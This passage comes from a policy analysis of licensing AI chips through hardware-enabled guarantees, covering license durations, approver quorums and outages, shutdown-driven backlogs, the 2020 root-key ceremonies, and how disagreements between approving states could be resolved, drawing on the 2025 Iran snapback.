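Petrie would remedy this by requiring proof of use before the regulator issues more licenses. The chip would show which licenses it had used by producing an attestation, a report on its own state signed with a private key that only the chip holds. If the regulator allowed each chip no more than two unused licenses of 6.8 days, a chip could never have more than about 20 days of licensed running time left, including the license in use.

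*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a broader check, in which chips would produce signed certificates of their work. An inspector who knew how many chips a developer had, and how much they had run, could compare the total with the certificates and notice if some were missing. Chips could also lose some functions if they did not receive confirmation, within an expected time, that their certificates had arrived.

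Both checks require data to leave the site, so they conflict with inbound-only links. An isolated data center could avoid sending challenges by using licenses that approvers sign in advance, but it would still have to send usage reports if the regulator wanted proof that it was not saving those licenses. A usage report could be smaller and less frequent than a set of challenges.

### Idle chips

Owners can save up running time only if their licenses do not expire while the chip is idle, as with licenses that count clock cycles. Seven days' worth of cycles lasts 70 days if the chip runs a tenth of the time. During a halt, an owner could use the remaining cycles for the most valuable job, which might be the one the approvers wanted to stop. The formula gives the times for a chip that runs constantly, so a chip with this kind of license can last longer if it is sometimes idle.

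A license with a calendar date expires on that date whether or not the chip is in use. This gives the approvers a firm deadline but can be harsh on honest owners. A chip that spends three weeks in transit would arrive with its seven-day license expired, while one with a cycle-based license would arrive with its full allowance.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) combines a budget of work and a time window in one signed license. Approvers would issue licenses through a slow online process, and the chip would check each use against the budget locally. If the chip stops when either limit is reached, an owner gains nothing by leaving it idle. However, the time window again requires a clock that the owner cannot set back.

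Approvers could still provide a reserve by signing a license for each of the next four weeks, with each one valid only in its own week. The owner would have four weeks of protection against an outage but could not build up more, because each license expires at the end of its week.

### A test against a proposed waiting period

The right length for a license depends partly on how quickly a halt needs to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined possible legislation for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It includes a waiting period during which developers could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the suggested length as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could increase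 substantially. Amodei's proposal is not about chip licensing, but it indicates how long a restriction of this kind might last.

Suppose a regulator tried to enforce such a wait by refusing to renew a developer's licenses from the day the wait began. With 90-day licenses renewed monthly, the chips would run for another 60 to 90 days. They would stay on throughout a 60-day wait and be off for at most 30 days of a 90-day wait. With 30-day licenses renewed weekly, the chips would be off for 30 to 37 days of a 60-day wait. With seven-day licenses renewed daily, they would be off for 53 or 54 days of it.

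Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. It will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future AI, and the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A 30-day license renewed weekly would outlast that wait, and even a seven-day license would last about half as long as the wait. Lifland, who favors longer waits, estimates that a 14-day wait kept throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. If so, a license that took a month to expire could cancel most of the benefit.

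The delay matters less when approvers can see the need for a halt in advance. A large training run takes weeks, so approvers who knew about one could issue licenses that expired on the day it was due to finish. But they could not shorten licenses already in use, so they would need up to 90 days' notice with 90-day licenses and up to a week with seven-day licenses.

Stopping the chips would also restrict much more than the wait Amodei describes, which applies to one use of a new model and leaves a developer free to run its other services. A flexHEG might be able to enforce a narrower rule if its designers found a way to recognize the forbidden work. But the owner could wait to install that rule until the current license expired, so it would take just as long to come into force.

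## When approvers are offline

A license can run out even if nobody wants the chip to stop. A damaged cable may cut the chip off from its approvers, or an approver may lose a signing key or the equipment that uses it. A government office may close or fall behind. Cryptographers may find a flaw in the signature scheme, so that nobody can trust licenses that depend on it. Sabotage and refusals to sign have the same effect on the chip but call for different remedies.

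The harm from an accident depends on how many approvers it takes offline and for how long. A simple probability calculation gives a first estimate of both, but it badly underestimates the risk from office closures.

### The odds of missing a quorum

Suppose each of n approvers is reachable with probability p, and their failures are independent, so that one approver's failure makes no other failure more likely. The probability that at least k of them can sign is

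P(quorum) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly i approvers are reachable.

If five approvers are each reachable 99% of the time and all five must sign, the probability of a quorum is 0.99^5 ≈ 0.951, so licensing fails about 4.9% of the time. If three signatures are enough, licensing fails only when at least three approvers are unreachable at once. There are ten ways to pick three absent approvers, each with a probability of 0.01^3 × 0.99^2, for a total of about 0.001%. Cases with four or five absences add almost nothing to that total.

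| Rule | Time without a quorum | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One approver alone | 1% | 3.7 days |
| 5 of 5 | 4.9% | 18 days |
| 4 of 5 | 0.098% | 8.6 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 5 minutes |

Requiring all five approvers to sign off makes approval about five times as likely to be unavailable as relying on one approver, while allowing one of the five to be absent makes it about a tenth as likely.

The figures in the last two rows depend heavily on approvers failing independently. Five approvers might all use the same signing software, and one faulty update could then disable them together. A war could do the same to approvers in neighboring countries. Suppose a tenth of each approver's downtime comes from a cause that takes all five offline at once. Each is still reachable 99% of the time, but the shared cause alone removes the quorum 0.1% of the time. That is about nine hours a year, compared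 with five minutes under the 3-of-5 rule if failures were independent. Recruiting more approvers doesn't help if the same cause would take them offline too. It would be better for the existing five to use different software, power supplies and networks.

### How often an outage would stop the chips

When approvers lose their quorum, a chip stops only if the outage lasts longer than the chip's buffer, which is the running time the chip is sure to have left when the outage begins. Suppose these outages happen twice a year and their lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of 12 hours. The chance that an outage lasts longer than t hours is then e^(−t/12). For a three-day buffer, this is e^(−6), or about 0.0025. With two outages a year, a chip would be expected to stop about 0.005 times a year, or once every 200 years.

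A one-day buffer would lead to 0.27 stoppages a year, or about one every four years. If the average outage lasted 24 hours instead of 12, the three-day buffer would lead to about one stoppage every ten years. These inputs are only illustrative, because they can't be measured until such a system is in operation.

The exponential distribution also implies that an outage will last another 12 hours on average, however long it has already lasted. That is plausible for broken equipment if engineers are working on the fault and may find it at any moment. It makes no sense when an agency has closed because it has no legal authority to spend money, since its staff can't return until the legislature acts.

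### Government shutdowns

US agencies that depend on annual funding must suspend most of their work if Congress fails to renew it. One such shutdown began on December 22, 2018, and lasted 35 days. The staff who maintained many government websites were furloughed, and the sites' security certificates began to expire. *U.S. Government Website Certificates Are Not Being Renewed Due to the Shutdown* (Neto, 2019) cites a count by the internet services company Netcraft, which found that more than 80 certificates on .gov sites had lapsed by mid-January. SecurityWeek later reported more than 130 affected domains, including one belonging to the White House.

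Most of these sites failed open, showing a warning that visitors could bypass. Netcraft's Paul Mutton worried that people intent on a task tend to ignore such warnings and would be exposed to anyone intercepting their connection, according to OODA Loop's *TLS Certificates for Many .gov Domains Not Renewed Due to Government Shutdown* (2019). Other sites failed closed because they were configured to make browsers refuse any insecure connection. One of them, manufacturing.gov, would not load at all, according to iTnews' *US .gov sites dropping like flies as certs expire*.

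The companies that issue certificates were not part of the shutdown, but the people who should have requested and installed the new certificates were absent. A data center's license could also lapse because its own staff are absent. Automatic renewal would prevent this, as long as someone at the approver is still signing.

Only certificates that expired during the 35-day shutdown caused trouble. If all certificates lasted a year and owners renewed them on the last day, about 10% would expire during a shutdown of that length. If chip licenses lasted 90 days and were renewed the same way, 39% would expire. If they lasted 35 days or less, all of them would expire and every chip would stop.

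The 2025 shutdown affected an office that could plausibly become a chip approver, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licenses, including those for AI chips. Commerce closed on October 1 and reopened on November 13, 43 days later. On October 20 the NSSF (2025), a firearms trade association, told its members that BIS was accepting export-license applications but processing only emergency cases. BIS managers were trying to resume normal processing, which required new staffing guidance and clearance from the White House budget office.

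During the 2025 shutdown, an exporter could ask for priority by email, with a short justification based on national security or the safety of life and property, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety*. A hospital might have renewed its chip licenses this way, but a company that trains commercial models might not have qualified. A government could avoid this problem by classifying license signing as a national security function, since the Department of Commerce (2025) kept those functions running. It would have to do so before a shutdown, because BIS was still seeking permission to resume ordinary work nearly three weeks into the 2025 shutdown.

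In the outage model, a 43-day outage, 86 times the average length, has a probability of about 1 in 10^37. In reality, two closures of more than a month began within seven years of each other. If one such closure happens every seven years and halts signing, closures alone would stop chips with a three-day buffer about 0.14 times a year, nearly 30 times the rate from short outages. Two events are too few to give a reliable rate, but they do show that short outages are the smaller part of the problem.

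Ninety-day licenses renewed every 30 days would have lasted through the shutdown, at the cost of intended halts that take 60 to 90 days.

### Backlogs

An approver can also be open but too slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 export-license applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average was 38 days in fiscal 2023 and 60 in 2024, so most of the slowdown came before the shutdown. BIS describes its pace as expeditious and notes that it is well within the 90 days the law allows.

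Companies report longer waits than the official average. In CSIS's early 2026 survey, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 33% reported more than 300. Only 31 people, mostly from large semiconductor firms, gave substantive answers, and CSIS warns that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that some applications had been pending for one to two years. These accounts could be consistent with the official average, which covers only applications that BIS has finished processing.

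The causes are disputed. A Bloomberg investigation, reprinted by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, found that BIS had lost 101 employees, 19% of its staff, since 2024. It also reported that senior officials wanted to review nearly every license. A person familiar with the bureau denied that closer control had caused a backlog and attributed the drop in processed licenses partly to the shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the bureau's leadership, complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that officials were holding routine applications indefinitely despite the 90-day limit.

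Export licensing is an imperfect guide to chip licensing because officials examine each export application on its merits. But if every chip renewal needed a similar review, an average review time of 62 days would make 30-day licenses unworkable. Operators would have to apply for each license about two months ahead, before they had received the previous one. A 90-day license would leave 28 days to spare, but only if the operator applied for renewal on the license's first day and the review took no longer than average.

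Approvers could avoid this by separating review from signing. They might review an operator once a year and let a machine sign short licenses in between, unless they told it to stop. They could still halt the chips without sending them an order, by switching off the signing machine and letting the licenses expire. But they would have to notice a reason to do so, whereas case-by-case review makes them check before each license is signed.

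A backlog can keep chips waiting for approval long after the office reopens. When the 2018–19 shutdown ended, BIS staff told exporters that they would take applications in the order received, according to FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog*. During the 2025 shutdown, another Commerce office, which handles trade cases, received 8,535 documents. The Department of Commerce (2025) wrote on December 5, three weeks after reopening, that staff were still working through them.

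A signing machine could clear a 43-day backlog of renewals in hours, but an office that reviews each renewal by hand, and can handle 25% more than normally arrive, would need 172 days. Such an office should at least handle applications in order of expiry date, so that the chips closest to stopping come first.

### The root-zone ceremonies of 2020

The internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses, has a signing process much like that of a chip with several approvers. Its records carry signatures so that computers can detect forgeries, and the chain of signatures depends on one master key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps copies of the key in secure hardware in California and Virginia. Four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites for a "ceremony" where they use the key to sign material for the next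 quarter. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site must normally attend. If the signatures expired, computers that check them would reject the records, so the system is fail-closed.

On February 11, 2020, the day before a root key-signing ceremony, a safe holding essential equipment failed to open while staff were replacing its lock. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, which triggered the lock's defenses against burglars, according to *Root KSK Management in 2020* by Kim Davies (2020), who ran the process as head of IANA, ICANN's technical arm. The ceremony took place four days late, the first delay in ten years.

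Internet users didn't notice the delay, because the ceremony was to produce signatures for April to June, and nobody would need them until 49 days after its planned date. ICANN also had an identical second facility in Virginia, which IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) named as a fallback. The more immediate worry for Davies's team was whether they could finish before the volunteers had to fly home.

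The pandemic disrupted the next ceremony, due in Virginia on April 23, because travel restrictions affected all seven volunteers at once. Under the independence assumption, a 3-of-7 quorum whose members are each available 99% of the time should fail about twice in a billion attempts. Three of the volunteers lived in the United States, and only two of those could attend on the planned date. ICANN had spread the volunteers around the world to make collusion harder, a precaution that Davies called "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from this kind of threat.

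A week beforehand, ICANN's board approved the fallbacks in *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020). If a ceremony with only US-based participants could not take place by May 8, staff in Los Angeles would hold one without the volunteers. If they could not do so by June 19, the board would decide whether to suspend signing and ask network operators worldwide to stop checking signatures. Suspending signing and checks would have made the system fail-open. ICANN expected this to create a high risk of widespread outages, because some operators would miss the request, and to damage trust in the signatures permanently. Without a ceremony or a suspension, checks would have begun to fail in July.

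Staff held the ceremony on time, but in California. Four volunteers sent their safe-deposit keys by courier in tamper-evident bags and followed the proceedings by video, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). Seven people were in the building. They signed nine months of material instead of the usual three, so that nobody would have to meet again before February 2021. Pavez (2020) announced that ICANN planned to sign another nine months of material at the next ceremony.

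ICANN held back the later signatures from the nine-month set and released them every three months, on the normal schedule. Chip approvers could do something similar by signing a year of weekly licenses in advance and leaving them with a custodian, who would give each operator one license a week. If the approvers' office closed for 43 days, the custodian would keep issuing licenses. If the approvers decided to halt a chip, they would tell the custodian to withhold its remaining licenses, and the chip would stop within about a week. If the owner held the licenses instead, the chip could keep running until they ran out.

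If approvers signed a year of licenses in advance and left them with a custodian, the custodian would be a single point of failure, and a thief who broke in could take the licenses. The approvers would also have to reach the custodian to order a halt. The method also rules out Petrie's 2025 security blocks with random challenges, because approvers cannot sign those challenges in advance.

### Lost keys and cut networks

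If an approver permanently loses its signing key, licensing can continue, but the remaining approvers will lack a quorum more often. Under the 3-of-5 rule above, four remaining approvers would lack a quorum about 0.06% of the time, or five hours a year. With three left, all of them would have to sign, and they would lack a quorum for about 11 days a year. After a third loss, no chip that relied on those keys could ever get another license.

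Petrie recommends several encrypted backups of each key in different places, with certified hardware to store and use them. Every extra copy is another target for thieves, which is one reason to combine backups with a quorum. The approvers should also replace a lost key while they still have enough signatures to authorize the change. A flexHEG could allow the replacement, because Petrie and Aarne envisage updates that change the rules for accepting later updates. A chip with its approvers' public keys built into the wiring could not accept a new key.

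If the network is cut, Petrie suggests using licenses that last for days, satellite links or physically transported storage devices. The amount of data seems manageable. If each chip of the 2025 design had 1,000 security blocks, as Petrie assumes in one calculation, a site with 100,000 chips would send out 1.6 gigabytes of 16-byte challenges. Replies signed with ECDSA, the scheme in Petrie's main design, are typically 64 bytes each, so 6.4 gigabytes would come back. A satellite link of 10 megabits per second could carry both in a little under two hours.

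A courier would have to take the challenges to the approvers and bring back the replies. If each leg took a day, the chips would need more than two days of running time left when the courier set out. They would also have to stay powered on, because a restart would presumably produce new challenges. Licenses that approvers can sign in advance need only a one-way trip.

A backup route is most useful if it doesn't depend on the same things as the main one. A satellite terminal that shares a power supply with the main network equipment may fail along with it. Davies applies the same reasoning to a possible standby key for the root zone, which would have to be kept in a different facility from the main key to avoid "fate sharing".

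### Replacing a signature scheme

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. It named no algorithms, so readers can't tell from it whether any proposed chip license is affected. An older, separate concern is that a powerful enough quantum computer could forge ECDSA signatures. The newer US post-quantum standards are meant to resist such computers. Licensed chips may run for five years or more, so their designers would need a way to switch signature schemes.

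If a flaw let outsiders forge licenses, the approvers would do better to keep signing until a replacement was in place, even though their natural reaction would be to stop using the scheme. If they stopped, chips that accepted only those licenses would shut down for honest operators, while forgers kept theirs running.

Petrie proposes putting several kinds of security block in each chip, with different signature algorithms, some of them resistant to quantum computers. Ideally, some blocks would use no cryptography. A forger who broke one algorithm would satisfy only the blocks that used it, and the others would still stop the chip. Honest operators could keep running their chips as long as the approvers kept issuing replies for every kind of block.

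Larger signatures would take longer to send over the backup routes. ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, has signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, about 38 times the size of a typical ECDSA signature. If every block in the 100,000-chip site used it, the replies would grow from 6.4 to about 240 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send over the satellite link. Designers could avoid this if they found a way to cover many challenges with one signature.

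With the 2024 design, the manufacturer could switch signature schemes through a firmware update, but the chip checks another signature to confirm that the update is genuine. If the same flaw affected that signature, an attacker could install firmware with no license check. To prevent this, the manufacturer would need to use different schemes for licenses and updates from the start.

A chip with only one signature scheme in its wiring would have to be replaced to change schemes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development. Their estimate is for flexHEGs, but new signature circuits would have to go through the same cycle. Changing schemes would therefore take roughly four to eight years, so the chip has to include a spare scheme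 before anyone knows it will be needed.

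## When approvers disagree

A missing signature does not show whether an approver is offline, undecided or refusing. A designer who wants chips to keep running through outages but stop after refusals therefore needs another way to distinguish outages from refusals.

### Refusals and silence

An owner would have no reason to deliver a signed refusal to the chip, but such refusals could still help the approvers. Each approver could post a signed entry every day in a log that the others can read, stating whether it is ready to sign, undecided or opposed. A missing entry would suggest an outage, so the others could tell whether they needed to fix a technical problem or negotiate.

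An approver that wants to refuse may prefer to post nothing, because a signed refusal is lasting proof of who stopped the chips, and other governments could cite it when they retaliate. If the approver instead blames a broken signing computer, the chips still stop, but it leaves no such proof and can start signing again later without appearing to give in. The other approvers would find this excuse hard to disprove, at least for the first few days. If it claimed that it had signed but the message got lost, they would simply ask for another copy.

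Some committees avoid this problem by counting silence as consent. In the UN committee that oversees sanctions on Iran, the chair's proposed decisions take effect unless a member objects within ten days (Sedehi 2026, *UN Sanctions on Iran*). Under a similar rule for chips, an approver would have to object openly to stop one. The chip could not apply the rule itself, because its owner could hide objections from it. Instead, a secretariat could collect objections and sign the license if ten days passed without one. The chip would then need only the secretariat's signature, so the approvers would have to trust the secretariat to report objections honestly.

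### Different thresholds for new rules and old ones

The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* proposed firmware that several parties would renew jointly, but it had no rule for disagreements between them. *Part III* of the later flexHEG reports (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) supplies one. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, whose public keys would go into each device during assembly. All of them would have to sign any change to the rules. Because each set of rules expires, for example after three months, a deadlock could stop every chip. To prevent that, a smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, could sign an extension of the current rules.

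Suppose five approvers have agreed on rules that expire on June 30. In May, four of them want to halve the size of the largest permitted training run, and the fifth refuses. Without an extension, every chip under the agreement would lock down at the end of June. An extension would keep the existing limit in force until the end of September while the five keep negotiating.

Aarne and Petrie want unanimity for new rules because it prevents one group of states from writing rules for its own political ends. They also consider a k-of-n vote. Under that system, a state without enough votes to block a proposal might face a rule that slows a type of chip that it uses more than others do. The other states might also use their votes to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. For these reasons, the major states would probably insist on a veto. Smaller states could share one seat as a bloc.

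The drawback of requiring unanimity is that a new restriction takes effect only when the most risk-tolerant approver accepts it. A larger group of approvers tends to include someone more risk-tolerant, and it also takes longer to negotiate rules for a technology that changes quickly.

### How many signatures an extension should need

If an extension needs e signatures out of n, any e approvers can grant it and any n − e + 1 can block it. Each increase of one in e therefore means that it takes one more approver to prolong the old rules and one fewer to stop the chips.

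| Signatures needed to extend, out of five | Smallest group that can extend the rules | Smallest group that can block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If one signature is enough to extend a chip's license, a disagreement never stops a chip, and an outage stops one only if it takes every approver offline. But an approver who likes the current rules can keep them forever by vetoing every change and signing every extension.

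If all five approvers must sign, any one of them can threaten to stop every chip unless the others give it what it wants. Economists call this hold-up when the others have already committed themselves. States that have filled their data centers with flexHEG chips would find it hard to resist. They could leave the agreement by making chips without the mechanism, but only gradually, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Aarne and Petrie add that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

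A majority rule is a middle option, but it works less well in a small group. With three approvers, a majority is two, so any two can block an extension to make demands of the third. The danger depends partly on the form of the extension. If a single message extends every chip, two approvers who withhold it also stop their own chips. The two have more power if each extension names particular chips, because they can extend their own and leave out the third's.

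### Secret extensions

A low threshold also makes it easier to cheat. Suppose new evidence of danger persuades all five approvers to sign stricter rules in May, but one of them also secretly signs an extension of the old rules. That approver installs the new rules in data centers that the others can inspect, and the extension in one that they can't. The chips there can't detect that newer rules exist, so each further extension lets them run under the old rules for another three months.

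Aarne and Petrie discuss several remedies, which approvers could combine. A higher threshold would force the cheat to find accomplices, but it would also make hold-up easier. Every chip could also report which version of the rules it was using and be protected against reverting to an older version. That would expose a cheat who had to account for every chip, but a government could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit when it had moved them to the secret data center.

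They call a similar difficulty the "missing chips problem" and suggest that a government could rebuild confidence by proving that it had denied licenses to the missing chips. This would work only if licenses name individual chips. A general extension protects a state from selective refusals, but it would also help a state that hides chips, because the missing chips would keep running along with all the others.

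The most ambitious remedy is to lock each approver's private key inside its own flexHEG processor. The processor would put a serial number or time stamp on each message and keep track of what it had signed, so that an approver could not sign two conflicting messages. An approver that had secretly extended the old rules through September could not sign new rules for the same months, and the other approvers would notice. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

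Backup keys complicate that design, because the record of past signatures is reliable only if all copies of the key share it. Petrie and Aarne make a related point in their technical report. Anyone can prove that an approver signed an update by producing the signature, but proving that it did not sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key.

### A state that has escaped the rules

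In the worst case that Aarne and Petrie describe, a state finds a way around the flexHEG on its own chips, which then no longer need anyone's permission to run. If an extension needs every approver's signature, that state can refuse to sign, and its rivals' chips will lock down when the rules expire. Its own chips will keep running, so an approver that appears to be refusing on principle may have the least at stake.

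An extension by majority would keep the rivals' chips running, but the old rules would still bind the rivals and not the state that has escaped. Relaxing those rules takes every signature, including that state's. The rivals might not even be able to fix the flaw that let it escape, since a firmware update counts as a change and so also needs every signature. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a one-sided failure could make a binding ruleset unacceptable to many key states.

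A partial answer is to set different thresholds for different kinds of update, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. A majority might be enough to change a number within a preset range, while a change to the whole system might need a supermajority. If a majority could also approve security fixes, one hostile approver could not block them. However, the devices would need a reliable test of what counts as a fix, or a majority could pass any rule by calling it one.

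### The case for a veto over continued operation

An extension rule is meant to avoid a halt. Aarne and Petrie also consider the opposite view, that an approver should be able to stop the whole industry's chips by refusing to sign. The argument is that if advanced AI could endanger all of humanity, a state whose people would share the danger has a claim to be asked before the work continues. A veto over continued operation ensures that AI development proceeds only with the consent of every major party.

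The rules that approvers signed can become more dangerous over time, even if the rules themselves don't change. Aarne and Petrie note that better algorithms could eventually make even computations below a fixed limit dangerous. An approver that accepted a limit of 10^26 operations knew roughly what developers could build with that many. Two years later, developers may be able to build something far more capable within the same limit. Making the current rules easy to extend would treat the approver's earlier signature as consent to a risk it never considered.

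A veto over extensions would also correct an imbalance in the scheme. If new restrictions need every signature but extensions need only one, the approver most comfortable with risk decides how strict the rules are. If extensions also need every signature, the most cautious approver gains comparable power. It cannot impose stricter rules alone, but it can refuse to extend the old ones until the others agree to tighten them. Some people might also welcome that leverage for other purposes, such as a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

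An approver can use its veto for any purpose. A state with few AI chips could stop everyone else's, while losing little itself, to win a dispute over trade or territory. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the veto to chips used for AI research and development. Chips that run finished systems, particularly critical ones, would operate under a baseline ruleset that prevented their use for research. This makes the veto much easier to defend, because a refusal would delay new models without switching off existing services. This limit depends on a reliable way to separate the two kinds of work, and an approver that has escaped the rules could still halt its rivals' research while continuing its own.

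### A license from any one state

For simple on-off licenses, Aarne and Petrie describe the reverse arrangement, in which a chip could run with a license from any one of a set of major states and would stop only if all of them refused. The purpose is to prevent any one government from using the license system to shut down a rival's data centers.

The same protection would cover a rival's dangerous projects. Each of the five could license its own chips and its allies' chips indefinitely, so the license would not restrain any of them. It could stop only an owner that all five opposed, such as a terrorist group with stolen chips.

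States that wanted to restrain one another could combine this license with a shared ruleset. Any one state could license a chip to run, so no state could switch off a rival's chips by withholding a license. The states would decide together what the chips could run, and they would still have to choose what happened when the ruleset expired.

### How the default changes the bargain

Most disputes between approvers would probably end in a deal before the chips stopped, but the default would still affect the terms of that deal. A standard model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 shows how.

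Suppose parties A and B will have 100 units of benefit to divide if they agree on new rules. Without an agreement, A gets dA and B gets dB. In Nash's solution, they choose the shares xA and xB that maximize the product of their gains from agreeing:

(xA − dA) × (xB − dB), where xA + xB = 100

The product is largest when the two gains are equal. Each party therefore receives its no-agreement payoff plus half of the surplus, and A's share is

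xA = dA + (100 − dA − dB)/2 = (100 + dA − dB)/2

Suppose state A has many AI chips and state B has few. If the chips keep running during a dispute, A gets dA = 60 without a deal and B gets dB = 30, so a deal gives A (100 + 60 − 30)/2 = 65. If the chips stop, A gets dA = 0 without a deal and B gets dB = 20 from the rest of its economy, so a deal gives A (100 + 0 − 20)/2 = 40.

| Without an agreement | dA | dB | A receives | B receives |
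|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips keep running | 60 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| Chips stop | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Chips stop, but B has escaped the rules | 0 | 70 | 15 | 85 |

Changing the default moves 25 units from A to B without changing what an agreement is worth. B would get 20 units instead of 30 if the talks failed, but it gains in the negotiation because A has much more to lose. Only the difference between dA and dB matters, so a halt that lowered both by the same amount would leave the two sides' shares unchanged. The last row shows why an escaped state is so hard to bargain with.

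The numbers are invented, but the result suggests that either default would favor some states over others. States with many chips have reason to prefer easy extensions, while those with few have reason to prefer a veto. Both groups could sincerely argue for their preference on safety grounds.

Nash's model assumes that both parties know the payoffs and always reach a deal. It works badly if they disagree about the default. If A is sure that the chips will keep running, it expects 65 units, and if B is sure that they will stop, it expects 60. Together they expect 125 units, but only 100 are available. A deal is still possible, since A would gain from anything above 60 and B from anything above 20, but each would hold out for more than the other was willing to give.

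### The snapback of 2025

The UN Security Council has used a rule that set in advance what would happen if its members disagreed. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from UN sanctions. Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal, ended the sanctions and set out how they could return. A new sanctions resolution would have needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), so Russia or China could have blocked it. The "snapback" procedure removed that obstacle by having the Council vote instead on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so they would return if that resolution failed.

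Under the text published by the United Nations, a state that is party to the deal can notify the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council does not adopt a resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution, an arrangement Sedehi calls a "reverse veto".

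The relief worked like a fail-open license until a party complained. It then lapsed after 30 days unless the Council renewed it without a veto. A custodian could do something similar for chip approvers by issuing short licenses and stopping 30 days after any approver objected, unless all of them agreed to continue.

The resolution's expiry date also favored Iran. Its provisions would end on October 18, 2025, and the sanctions could no longer snap back after that. A state that wanted to use the procedure therefore had to complain by about mid-September.

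France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on August 28. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, the British representative told the Council that her country had offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with international inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. The bargaining model would predict such an offer because the default favored the European states, so they could ask for something in return for postponing it.

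The leverage did not produce a deal. The three states said Iran "did not engage seriously" with the offer, while Iran's foreign minister said Iran had made good and workable proposals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. On September 19, the Council rejected the resolution to continue the relief, with four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions. Russia and China then asked for six more months, but the Council rejected that too. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on September 27, according to RFE/RL's *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails* (2025).

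### A disputed result

Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions came back. According to Sedehi, they argue that the three European states had to complete the nuclear deal's own dispute procedure, which could take 50 days in total, before complaining to the Council. They also argue that those states acted in bad faith and had broken their own commitments under the deal. In their view, the complaint was void and Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October. The United Kingdom answers that the resolution requires only a notification. Sedehi points out that the three European states had earlier criticized Iran for skipping the same procedure.

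Russia's ambassador predicted that the Council would be living in "two parallel realities" (The National, 2025). The permanent members were still divided in June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The Secretariat, the UN's staff, treats the sanctions as in force and has restored the sanctions committee's website. Russia objected that the Secretariat should not take sides and asked it to remove the announcement. A secretariat that signed chip licenses could expect the same complaint, and its decision would have a more immediate effect than a notice on a website.

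Enforcement has also suffered. The sanctions committee decides by consensus, so Russia and China can block its decisions and even its agenda. A panel of experts was supposed to monitor violations, but appointing its members also requires consensus, which the Council never reached, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that the panel's mandate was due to expire on September 26, 2026. The United States proposed extending it by a year, and eleven members voted in favor, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal on September 17, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). A Russian veto had also ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea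 in 2024. The permanent members split the same way over the Iran sanctions and the panel, but the sanctions could return without a vote in their favor, while the panel needed one to continue.

Licensed chips would make it harder for states to act on conflicting views of whether a decision is valid, because the chips would check signatures instead of legal arguments. A state that rejected the outcome could not keep its chips running by declaring the procedure void. But if its chips stopped because an approver improperly refused to sign, the state could not restart them by proving that the refusal was improper. Approvers would therefore have to settle in advance many questions that diplomats can leave open.

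One such question is what happens when an approver leaves the agreement. The United States withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that it could still trigger snapback, the return of UN sanctions, because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant. The UN did not restore the sanctions at that time.

A state that left the agreement would keep its private key, and the chips would still require its signature for every rule change. Under Aarne and Petrie's scheme, removing its key would be a rule change, so the state could veto its own removal. The approvers could avoid this by allowing a member to be removed without its consent, but then the other members could also expel a state that had stayed in the agreement and merely refused to sign.

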